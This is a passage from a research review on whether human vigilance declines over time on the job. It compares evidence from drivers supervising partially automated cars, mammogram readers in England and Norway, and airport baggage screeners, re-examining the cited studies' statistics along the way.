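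Simulators remove the danger of a crash, which might make drivers less careful. Cabrall et al. found major differences between simulator and road studies in drivers' instructions and surroundings, so a decline in vigilance in one setting may not occur in the other.

In a road study by Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018), people drove a Tesla Model S with and without its Autopilot system. With Autopilot on, drivers were less physiologically aroused and responded more slowly to signals at the edge of their vision. These differences could have been present from the first minute, so they do not by themselves show a vigilance decrement.

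A later study by Biondi's group comes closer to measuring a decrement on the road. According to Jalal Eddine and colleagues, people responded to a detection task while driving manually or with partial automation, and their performance declined more steeply with automation. This supports the conditional claim, since dividing the work differently changed how fast people got worse. But the detection task uses an artificial signal to measure how much attention drivers have to spare, and a driver who is slow to respond to it might still notice a lorry pulling out.

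Drivers also look away from the road more when automation is on. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with automation. This is evidence that drivers pay less attention with automation, but not that their attention declines during the drive.

To see where the attention goes, Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator past roadside billboards for ten minutes in each mode. When the car drove itself, people were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them in a surprise test afterwards. But they looked at fewer billboards towards the end of the automated drive, so the study found no sign that distraction grew steadily, at least over ten minutes.

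Recent studies don't always distinguish low attention from declining attention. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people on four simulated city drives, each with six hazards or possible hazards. Drivers detected hazards earlier in daylight than after dark. The hazards, which included pedestrians approaching the road, were more realistic than cars that vanish in a third of a second. But the study compared lighting conditions and driving modes, not the beginning and end of a drive, and six events per drive would be too few to trace a decline.

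*Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (2025) cites some studies that found a lower workload with Level 2 automation and others that found no change. The strain that Greenlee's drivers reported may therefore have come from judging 15 or 30 cars a minute rather than from supervising the car itself.

### Changing the driver's job

A carmaker can help drivers watch, keep them involved in the driving, or stop relying on them to watch. The table shows how each approach divides the work.

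| Design | What the driver does | Does the driver have to watch for failures? | Is it hybrid work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 automation with prompts or driver monitoring | Supervises while the car checks or prompts the driver | Yes | Yes |
| Shared control | Steers together with the car | Yes, while also steering | Yes |
| Conditional automation | Does other things until the car asks for help | No | Yes, but the driver is a backup, not a monitor |
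| Fully driverless car | Travels as a passenger | No | No |

Older research on manual driving gives some support for prompts. Mishler and Chen cite an experiment in which a short spoken task every 15 minutes improved truck drivers' performance in a long simulated drive, and others in which trivia questions or word games helped. But they also cite a meta-analysis that linked mobile phone use to poorer hazard detection and more collisions. The helpful tasks were mostly brief and occasional, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous and to overlap with the driving. A carmaker that tries to keep drivers entertained could therefore make matters worse.

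Driver-monitoring systems detect signs of inattention, such as closing eyes. Scanlon and colleagues tested a small set of brain sensors worn around the ear and found that drivers' brain activity changed before their steering or eye closure did. Such sensors might reveal fatigue early, but the experiment did not test whether alerting drivers would help them notice more hazards. A camera that tracks the eyes can miss inattention, because a driver can look straight at the road while thinking about something else.

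In shared control, the driver and the car steer at the same time instead of trading the task back and forth, so the driver's hands stay active. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set out the arguments for shared and traded control in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, drawing on ten years of classroom debates between them. The paper does not test whether shared steering prevents a vigilance decrement.

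The comparisons with manual driving suggest that keeping drivers active would reduce the decline but not eliminate it. Scanlon's manual drivers drifted more within their lane as the hour went on. A monitoring system can measure that drift, but this signal is lost when the car does all the steering. Shared control might preserve some of it, depending on how much the car corrects the driver's errors.

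Conditional automation goes further by letting drivers do other things. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues explain in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* that the driver has to step in only when the car requests it. Other activities could also keep drivers awake. Mishler and Chen cite an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which people who read or watched videos were less likely to become drowsy than people who supervised the car. However, the participants had 20 seconds' notice before taking over, which a driver facing a sudden hazard would not get.

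In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) found that drivers who had a virtual meeting to attend to in a simulated car took over faster after an emergency-style warning than after a less urgent one. Each drive centered on a single critical event, so the result concerns how quickly a warning can get a driver to take over, not how well drivers keep watch.

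If conditional automation works, it will solve the carmaker's problem without refuting the universal claim, because nobody will be doing the sustained monitoring it describes. But conditional automation depends on the car detecting when it needs help. The hazards in Greenlee's experiments were ones the car could not detect, so it could not have warned the driver about them.

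## Breast screening records: accuracy over long sessions

Drivers who supervise a car can't choose when a hazard appears or how long it stays in view. Readers, the specialists who check mammograms (breast X-rays), have more control, because each image stays on the screen until they reach a decision. In other ways their job is much like a vigilance task. They look at the images of one woman after another, and only about one woman in a hundred has cancer, the same proportion as double jumps in Mackworth's clock test. Screening programmes record every decision and find out later who had cancer, so their records can show whether readers miss more cancers as a session goes on.

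### The reversed-order trial

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers normally work through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades late in the batch, it affects the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed reversing the order for one reader. Each reader would then be fresh for the women the other examined last, and might catch a cancer the other had missed.

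The trial in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch, typically of about 35 women, to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so they couldn't tell from the order which group a batch belonged to.

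Reversing the order made no significant difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. Their rates of disagreement were also similar (3.43% and 3.48%). If each reader was alert at a different time, they should have disagreed more when working in opposite orders.

This comparison is a weaker test of the decrement than the size of the trial suggests. Suppose each reader catches 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80% in the second, and that their misses are unrelated. Two readers working in the same order would together catch 99% in the first half and 96% in the second, an average of 97.5%, while two working in opposite orders would catch 98% throughout. With 10 cancers per thousand women, using opposite orders would catch 0.05 more cancers per thousand, but the researchers had designed the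 trial to detect a gain of 0.5. Each reader's detection rate would have to fall by more than 30 percentage points between the two halves to produce a gain that large.

In many centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that the software hid it for only 34% of women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 39% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33% if it was visible. Seeing the decision apparently influenced second readers, which would have made any effect of the order harder to detect. But the trial found no benefit in the 16 centres that hid the first decision either.

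A separate analysis of the first reader's decisions is more informative, although the researchers had not planned it. After adjustment for the women's age and previous screening, the odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.995, 95% confidence interval 0.938 to 1.055). The lower limit of that interval corresponds to a fall in detection of about 6% of its starting level. Teichner found an average loss of 10 percentage points, which would be a fall of about 12% if readers began by catching 80% of cancers. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the decline in a laboratory task has usually happened by then.

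### Up to 200 women without a break

Many readers worked through several batches in a row, so the same data could also be used to study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed decisions by 360 readers about 1,069,566 women. They treated a session as unbroken until a reader went 20 minutes without entering a decision. They also had three more years of cancer records. Screening had detected 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years. The researchers used the later cancers to estimate how many the readers had missed, although some had probably not been visible at screening.

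Neither the number of cancers readers detected nor the share they caught changed significantly as they worked through 200 women's cases. Half of all readings took 36 seconds or less, so 200 women would take a typical reader about two hours.

Readers did recall fewer women as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% by the 100th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. The average time they spent on each woman also fell, from 73.7 seconds to 60.6 and then 55.1. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls a year, nearly all of them of healthy women.

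Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues conclude that accuracy improved with time on task. Overall accuracy did improve, but when 99% of women are healthy, a reader who never recalled anyone would be right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often readers recall healthy women.

The finding on missed cancers is also less certain than it appears. For every five extra women in a session, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, the central estimate is a fall in the odds of roughly 8%, and the interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 3%. A loss of 10 percentage points over two hours would still fit the data. The evidence is firmer for the first 100 women, where the largest plausible fall in the odds is about 11%.

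### Other explanations for the pattern

These observations come from ordinary work, so the women or the readers at the end of a session might have differed from those at the beginning. For example, if women with early appointments were more likely to need further tests, recall would fall during a batch even if readers' judgement stayed the same.

The reversed batches help to rule out differences between the women as the explanation. The women one reader saw first were those the other saw last, yet recall rates and reading times fell over the session for readers working in either direction, so position in the session must have mattered.

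Differences between readers could also produce a false trend. Suppose one reader always recalls 5% of women and stops after 40, while another always recalls 3% and continues to 200. Neither reader changes, but the average recall rate drops from 4% to 3% after the 40th woman because only the stricter reader is still working. To address this, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis on sessions of at least a given length, so that the same readers contributed to the early and late results, and found that recall and reading time still fell.

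Readers might also have put difficult cases aside for later. The trial software recorded when they did this, and the pattern was the same whether or not the analysis included those cases.

Selection could still affect these results, because readers decided when to stop and those who felt their attention slipping may have stopped sooner. Sessions of 200 women may therefore come mainly from days when the reader felt able to continue. Comparing sessions of equal length doesn't remove this problem, because the reader's condition partly determined the length. The results show how readers perform when they are free to stop. Readers might do worse if an employer made them carry on.

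### A stricter threshold for recall

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the falling recall rate to a stricter criterion (c), because sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. Many laboratory tasks show this pattern.

They suggest that because readers started with a low threshold for recalling women, they missed few extra cancers when they raised it. A reader with a low threshold recalls many women whose images show only slight signs of cancer. Raising the threshold a little mostly removes these doubtful cases, while obvious cancers stay well above it.

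The two bell curves of signal detection theory give a rough estimate of how many more cancers a stricter reader would miss. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers and recalls 4.7% of healthy women. If the reader becomes stricter and recalls only 3.5% of healthy women, with d′ unchanged, the share of cancers caught falls to about 76%. Among a thousand women, 10 of whom have cancer, that means about 12 fewer unnecessary recalls and 0.4 more missed cancers. The real loss may be smaller if many cancers are so obvious that a slightly stricter reader would still catch them. But a loss of this size would be too small for the study to rule out. Whether 30 fewer unnecessary recalls justify one more missed cancer is a medical judgement that can't be made from the error rate.

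Breaks partly reversed the fall in recall rate. After at least eight hours away from reading, readers recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th woman. When the analysis started a new session after any break of 20 minutes or more, the rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% over a session. A short break therefore made readers more willing to recall women, but less so than a night away.

This fits Craig's observation that people initially report more signals than there are and then report fewer. The readers began with almost five recalls for every woman who had cancer and ended with about three. However, they must already have known that cancer is rare, because each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. A long run of normal images may instead lower a reader's immediate expectation of finding something, and a break may allow that expectation to recover.

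Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues explain the faster reading with a model of visual search by Wolfe and colleagues. In this model, an observer selects a suspicious area, decides whether it passes the threshold for reporting and, if not, moves on to another. A second threshold determines when the observer stops searching. If that threshold falls during a session, readers will spend less time on each woman.

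Giving up sooner should cause some misses, because readers can't report a tumour they never looked at. The researchers suggest that experts avoid most of these misses because they can sense that something is wrong within about a quarter of a second and search the most important areas first. This is plausible, but the study recorded decisions and times, not eye movements, so it can't confirm that readers searched this way.

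### The Norwegian records

A similar study in Norway found that detection declined slightly as a batch of readings went on. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. A batch lasted until the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. Radiologists correctly reported 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the 10th position in a batch and 3.6 at the 200th.

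The table gives the study's estimates of hits and false alarms at four positions. The values of d′ and c were calculated from those estimates using the standard formulas.

| Position in the batch | Cancers reported | Healthy women reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

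The radiologists reported a smaller share of cancers as the batch went on, but their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue hardly changed. Almost all of the decline came from a stricter criterion for reporting cancer. They also read faster, taking a median of 35 seconds at the 10th position in the batch and 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that the faster pace accounted for only 17% of the fall in correctly reported cancers.

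Some of the decline may have come from the order of the images. Radiographers or first readers sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, which radiologists then read early. The first three positions contained so many cancers that the researchers left them out of their main analysis. If this sorting also affected later positions to a lesser extent, the cancers at the end of a batch would have been fewer and harder to see.

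The study also left out cancers that appeared between screenings, so it counted a miss only when the other radiologist had reported the cancer. Known cancers, caught or missed, fell from about 4.6 per thousand readings at the 10th position in the batch to 4.3 at the 200th. Either there were fewer cancers late in the batch, or both radiologists were missing more of them. The English study avoided much of this uncertainty by following the women for three years.

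Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold caused more missed cancers in Norway than in England because the two programmes started from different thresholds. They cite detection rates of 42 per thousand women in Norway and 88 in England, but both figures are about ten times too high. For England, they report 8,761 cancers among 1,069,566 women, which is 8.2 per thousand. For Norway, they report 12,464 correct reports in 2,937,312 readings, which is 4.2 per thousand. The Norwegian rate also includes each examination twice, once for each radiologist. Together, the two radiologists found about 4.9 cancers per thousand examinations.

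England still found considerably more cancers per examination, but this is poor evidence that its readers were more generous. Norway screens women every two years and England every three, so more cancers can develop between English screenings. The false alarm rates point the other way, if anything. English readers wanted to recall about 4.3% of healthy women near the start of a session, while Norwegian radiologists reported 5.2% at the 10th position. (The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a Norwegian report could mean "probably benign" and led to a discussion before any recall.)

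The English and Norwegian results may not really differ, although only the Norwegian one was statistically significant. The central estimate from England is a fall of roughly 8% in detected cancers over 200 women, and the Norwegian fall from 4.0 to 3.6 is about 10%.

### Control over pace and breaks

Readers may have avoided a steep decline because they controlled the pace of their work. In the clock test, an observer whose attention lapses for two seconds may miss a double jump and can't go back to it. A mammogram stays in view, so a lapse may slow the reader down without causing a missed cancer. Readers can also look longer at a difficult image, although on average they sped up.

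They could also choose their own breaks. Even under the strictest definition in the English study, a pause of less than ten minutes did not end a session. In Bergum and Lehr's experiment, ten-minute rests between half-hour watches kept detection high, so short pauses might have helped maintain accuracy here.

Laboratory-style studies of radiology give some indirect evidence about pace. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six studies in which qualified staff read 27 to 100 cases in a session, of which 41% to 76% were abnormal. The table shows how the share of abnormal cases that readers caught changed over a session.

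| Images | Cases in a session | Change in abnormal cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | Up 15 points |
| Mammograms | 50 | Down 7 points (not significant) |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | Down 1 point (not significant) |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | Down 8 points |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | Down 41 points |

The largest fall by far came in the CT study, where the images scrolled past at a fixed speed. If readers can't stop the images, a lapse in attention can make them miss an abnormality, just as it can make people miss a signal in the clock test. But the CT study also used different images and different readers, and half the readers in its original experiment were trainees. Most of the studies used only a few different orders of cases, so harder cases could have come late by chance. To test the effect of pace properly, researchers would have to show the same images to two groups of readers,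 at a fixed speed for one group and at a speed the readers control for the other.

The other results are harder to attribute to lost attention. In the bone study, readers became 27 points better at clearing images without fractures, which could mean that they grew more cautious about reporting fractures. The two mammogram sets showed no significant fall, but they were also the shortest, so the re-analysis can't separate the effect of image type from that of session length.

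Experience probably helped the screening readers, but there is evidence that it isn't enough by itself. In an FAA laboratory experiment, air traffic controllers found more targets on a simulated radar display than other people did, and found them sooner. But after 90 minutes, both groups' detection times had increased by a similar amount. The screening readers also knew that a miss could harm a real patient, which is not a concern in an experiment.

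The English researchers recommend letting readers examine up to 200 women in a session and choose their own breaks. This is more reasonable than imposing a limit with little evidence behind it. According to Backmann and colleagues, European advice that performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes rests mainly on expert opinion. However, all the English readers already chose their own breaks, so the study can't show that they did better than they would have on a fixed timetable.

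These readers also had to judge every woman's images themselves and enter a decision. This kept them involved in a way that supervising an automatic system and waiting for it to fail does not.

### Errors late in long shifts

Other records show that radiologists make more errors towards the end of long shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images that trainees interpreted during shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between the trainee's interpretation and the final one occurred in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier.

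In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists interpret scans remotely. Major errors were more common in longer and busier shifts, and later in a shift. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors occurred an average of nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

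This is evidence of fatigue rather than a vigilance decrement, because a radiologist in the eleventh hour of a shift may have returned from a break five minutes earlier. Readers who perform steadily for two hours could still become unsafe by the end of a long day.

Workload may also affect accuracy. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found 1.34 errors per thousand scans on shifts with no more than 19 scans, and 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90. They call this 226% higher, but it is 126% higher. They did not examine shift length, so the busiest shifts may also have been the longest. Alternatively, radiologists may have rushed when they had more scans to read.

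Sensible scheduling may prevent some of these errors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Supervisors corrected night reports no more often than daytime ones. But the radiologists also had fewer reports to write per hour at night, so the rest periods may not fully explain this result.

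### Real jobs and the universal claim

Evidence from real work is scarce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but only four earlier studies of people doing their actual jobs. These were the Norwegian study, one study of baggage screeners and two of radar operators. Their definition of real-world research is narrow, since it leaves out experiments with drivers on public roads.

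The first radar study, a brief RAF report from 1944, found a decline after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. It did not record how many operators took part. The second was the NORAD study of 16 operators. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues count it as finding no decrement, but Pigeau et al. (1995), who reported it in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, conclude that a decrement can occur in a real task, although it is weaker than in laboratory studies.

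The English screening records are a better test of the universal claim than either radar study. Sessions were long and cancers were rare, but the records still include thousands of cancers, along with all the false alarms. They are strong evidence against the idea that people inevitably become much worse at finding rare targets within half an hour. They are weaker evidence against a small decline over two hours, since the estimates are consistent with one and the Norwegian radiologists seem to have had one.

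Defenders of the universal claim could reply that reading mammograms is not sustained monitoring, because the images stay in view and the reader can pause. This describes the job fairly, but it nearly concedes the conditional claim. If people avoid a steep decline when signals stay in view and they can set their own pace, the decline depends on conditions that some employers can change.

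## Airport baggage screening: the effect of time and workload

Airport screeners search X-rays of passengers' bags for guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited items. Like mammogram readers, they mostly decide when to move on to the next image, but often while passengers are waiting. European screeners also have less say over their breaks, because the law limits how long they may look at images.

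### The 20-minute limit

Under a 2015 EU regulation quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then spend at least ten minutes away from them. They don't have to rest during that time, and many move to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

The time limit on screening sessions doesn't come from research on baggage screening. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report that an airport security expert believes it is based on vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. American screeners work for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) write that the origin of the 30-minute limit is also unclear.

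Speed and colleagues doubt that the vigilance experiments are a good guide to baggage screening. In the studies that See and her colleagues pooled in 1995, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, whereas a screener can stop the conveyor belt or reverse it to look again. In earlier, security-sensitive research on American screeners, performance got worse over time in some studies, improved in others and stayed the same in the rest.

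The 20-minute limit has become more inconvenient as airports move screeners from the checkpoint to quiet rooms, where they inspect images sent over a network. Screeners must then walk back and forth to change jobs, so airports would like longer sessions.

### Threat image projection

Real bombs are so rare that airports can't use them to find out whether screeners get worse during a session. Airports instead use threat image projection (TIP), in which software inserts a stored X-ray of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message then shows whether the threat was an inserted one, and that another message appears if the screener misses an inserted threat. The hit rate is the share of inserted threats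 that the screener detects.

TIP also changes the screener's job. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports insert thre
images into 1% to 4% of bags. At a rate of 3%, a screener who checks seven bags a minute sees a test image about every five minutes. In Mackie's experiment, sonar operators who received only four artificial targets an hour showed no decrement. Screeners also get immediate feedback. EU rules require extra training for those whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Because several of the remedies from the laboratory are already in place, airport records can't show how screeners would perform without them.

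The test images are a reasonable but imperfect measure of detection. Buser and colleagues compared four years of TIP scores at one airport with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests, but screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the test images. If time on task mainly affects detection of hard-to-see threats, TIP will understate the decline.

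TIP also doesn't provide a false alarm rate, because a screener who rejects an ordinary bag may be right to do so. Passengers often pack water bottles or other prohibited but harmless items. Without this rate, researchers can't tell whether hits fall because screeners have become less sensitive to threats or less willing to reject bags.

### Simulated screening for one hour and four

Researchers can count false alarms in a simulation because they know what is in every bag. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed data from 66 certified screeners who worked without breaks for four hours or until they had inspected 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell, but sensitivity (A′) did not change. Compared with the first hour, false alarms were already lower in the second hour, but hits were significantly lower only in the third and fourth.

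Ghylin and colleagues also used response times to estimate how long screeners spent searching each image, rather than deciding and responding. The screeners searched for less time as the session went on, which could explain why both hits and false alarms fell.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the 20-minute limit because Ghylin and colleagues had only hourly totals, which would hide any decline in the first 20 minutes. They also rescaled the published rates for security reasons, so readers can't work out how many more threats the screeners missed.

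Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the 20-minute limit more directly. They gave 71 professional screeners two simulated hour-long sessions, a few weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. However, the screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which could matter if they had to work this way every day.

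"No decline" here mainly means no loss of sensitivity. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that the screeners' criterion shifted after the first 20 minutes. They became more cautious about reporting threats in the session where an eighth of the bags contained one, and less cautious in the session where half did. Hits may have followed the same pattern, but that result just missed statistical significance.

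Tiredness can't easily explain why the same people became stricter in one session and more lenient in the other. They seem to have adjusted to the number of threats they encountered, as Craig's account of probability matching predicts. The researchers had told them the proportion of threats in advance, so stating the true rate may not prevent the adjustment. Even the session with fewer threats had several times the proportion found at an airport with TIP, so screeners at work might become more cautious than these participants did.

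The break schedule also made little difference to performance in an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, which the 2023 paper describes. Novices screened simulated baggage for an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they chose. Every group could rest, so the result doesn't show that people can do without breaks.

Many airports are replacing flat X-ray images with three-dimensional ones that screeners can rotate and enlarge. *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, by Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, compared simulated versions of the two displays in experiments with 695 participants. People were slower but more accurate when they could manipulate the image. With both displays, they responded faster over time and became more likely to say that no target was present. Godwin and colleagues found no evidence that these changes differed between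 the displays.

### Records from airports

Three studies have used TIP records to follow screeners at work. In the earliest, published in 2016, Meuter and Lacherez analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. As Buser and colleagues describe it, time on task had no overall effect, but the result depended on task load, the number of images a screener inspects per minute. Hits were stable when the load was low. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, hits fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. That sounds modest, but it means that the share of threats they missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. (Buser's dissertation describes the fall as only 2 percentage points, which matches the figure for 20 minutes but not the one for 30.)

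Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial in a remote screening room, where 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to the usual 20. The first group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 34.7 minutes. Their hit rate fell over time when the load was high, but not significantly when it was average or low. At every load, they made decisions faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on. This pattern fits dynamic-allocation resource theory, which holds that people save effort by searching less.

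A misprint in the paper could reverse its main finding. The text gives the interaction between time and load as b = 0.140. A positive number would mean that hits held up *better* under a high load. But the paper's table gives an odds ratio of 0.869, and these two numbers should be related by:

odds ratio = e^b

Since e^0.140 is 1.150 and e^−0.140 is 0.869, the coefficient must be −0.140. The paper's graph supports this, because it shows hits falling only under a high load. Buser's dissertation also omits the minus sign.

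The largest study is *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024). It covers 642,035 test images that 1,482 screeners inspected over two years at a European airport, in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. Screeners detected fewer threats as a session went on, and the decline was slightly faster when the load was high. The same screeners worked both at the checkpoint and in a remote room. They detected more threats in the remote room, but detection declined by a similar amount in both places, so noise and impatient passengers are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

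### The size of the decline in percentage points

Latscha and colleagues report the effect of time as b = −0.025, which is hard to interpret on its own. It is the change in the logarithm of the odds of a hit when time on task increases by one standard deviation. The odds are the number of hits for every miss, so:

hit rate = odds/(1 + odds)

In their model, the odds at an average point in a session are 6.652, which is a hit rate of 86.9%. One standard deviation later, the odds are 6.652 × e^−0.025, or about 6.49, and the hit rate is 86.6%. The fall is therefore about 0.3 percentage points. (As a check, the same method turns the coefficient for remote screening, 0.104, into a gain of 1.14 points, which is the figure that Latscha and colleagues give.)

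The paper doesn't give the standard deviation in minutes, so estimating the change over a whole session requires an assumption. If test images are spread evenly over sessions of the same length, a session lasts √12, or about 3.5, standard deviations. The hit rate would then fall from about 87.4% to 86.4% during a 20-minute session. That is about one extra miss per hundred threats, or about a tenth of the loss Teichner found in laboratory experiments.

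The table applies the same method to the 2023 trial, using 35 minutes as the session length. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average load at each airport.

| Task load | Buser and colleagues, 35 minutes | Latscha and colleagues, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up 3 points | Down 0.6 points |
| Average | Down 3 points (not significant) | Down 1.0 points |
| High | Down 10 points | Down 1.4 points |

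These are rough estimates, because real sessions varied in length. The rise under a low load in the 2023 trial may also be a product of the statistical model, which assumes that the effect of time changes by the same amount with each step up in load. Under that assumption, a steep fall under a high load raises the estimate for a low load.

### Why a small study can miss a real decline

Buser and colleagues estimate that the hit rate fell by about 3 points over 35 minutes under an average load, at least as fast as the significant decline that Latscha and colleagues found. Buser and colleagues describe the rate as stable because the fall was not statistically significant, but their smaller study had too little data to distinguish such a fall from chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about half a point.

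Suppose screeners detect 87% of test images at the start of a session and 86% at the end. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, researchers would need about 18,000 test images from the start and as many from the end. If detection fell by 10 percentage points instead, they would need only about 230 from each. The 2023 analysis had 6,332 in total. A study of that size can rule out a large decline under ordinary conditions, but it can't show that there is no decline.

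Latscha and colleagues' records contain only about two test images per session, so measuring a fall of one point took hundreds of thousands of sessions. With so few images per session, the records also can't show whether most screeners declined a little or a few declined a lot.

The comparison between the two groups in the 2023 trial has the same weakness. Screeners in the longer sessions detected 85.5% of test images overall, and those limited to 20 minutes detected 85.7%. But hit rates varied so much between screeners that, with about 20 people in each group, the true difference could easily be 4 percentage points in either direction.

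### Reconciling the results on workload

A high load made a large difference in the two smaller field studies but little in the largest. Sample size doesn't explain this, but the way researchers measured load may be part of the reason. Buser and colleagues calculated it from the start of each session, so their figures could reflect a sudden rush. Latscha and colleagues had only each screener's average for the whole day. A screener who had one frantic session and several quiet ones would appear to have had an ordinary load, which would hide much of the effect of the rush.

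Session length may matter too. In Meuter and Lacherez's study, the hit rate fell by 2 points in the first 20 minutes and by another 5 in the next 10. Latscha and colleagues excluded sessions longer than 25 minutes, so they would have missed most of a late decline like this.

However, the studies differ on what counts as a high load. The totals in the 2023 paper imply that its screeners averaged about seven images a minute. Meuter and Lacherez would have classed that as high, yet Buser and colleagues found no significant decline at that pace. The airports may have had different scanners, bags or staff, so a threshold found at one may not apply at another.

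It is also unclear how much a high load contributes to the decline. The studies measured load by how many images screeners inspected, which depends partly on how fast they choose to work. A screener who gets bored and rushes will inspect more images per minute and probably miss more threats. The records would then show a high load and a falling hit rate, even if the number of passengers had not changed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign screeners to receive images at a fixed fast or slow pace.

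### The freedom to stop early

The 2023 trial is weaker evidence about hour-long sessions than its design suggests, because the average session lasted only 35 minutes. Screeners gave a reason for stopping early in 436 of the 1,170 sessions, and in 129 of those they had chosen to stop rather than being interrupted. As with the mammogram readers, the results might be worse if an employer made everyone continue.

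This is less of a problem for an employer who is willing to let screeners decide when to stop. Unlike the screeners who worked without breaks in the 2020 simulation, those in the longer sessions reported no more distress than their colleagues. They also reported feeling more engaged. They may have liked deciding when to stop, but they may also have enjoyed spending more time away from the checkpoint. In a survey, 15 of them said that, on average, screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and the ideal session lasted about 32.

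### Differences between screeners

The effect of time is small compared with the differences between screeners. In Latscha and colleagues' model, a screener one standard deviation above the average detects about 92% of test images, while a screener one standard deviation below it detects about 80%. That 12-point gap is about 12 times the estimated decline over a 20-minute session. Latscha and colleagues conclude that airports could gain more by improving selection and training than by moving screeners to a quieter room. By the same argument, better selection and training could also help more than shortening sessions that last only 20 minutes.

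The decline still matters despite these differences, since even a good screener can get worse during a session. The largest study is evidence of a small average decline even in a job with regular test images, feedback and some control over the pace, which suggests that these features don't completely remove the vigilance decrement. But an average loss of about one point is much smaller than the steep, unavoidable decline that people often have in mind when they say that nobody can monitor for more than half an hour.

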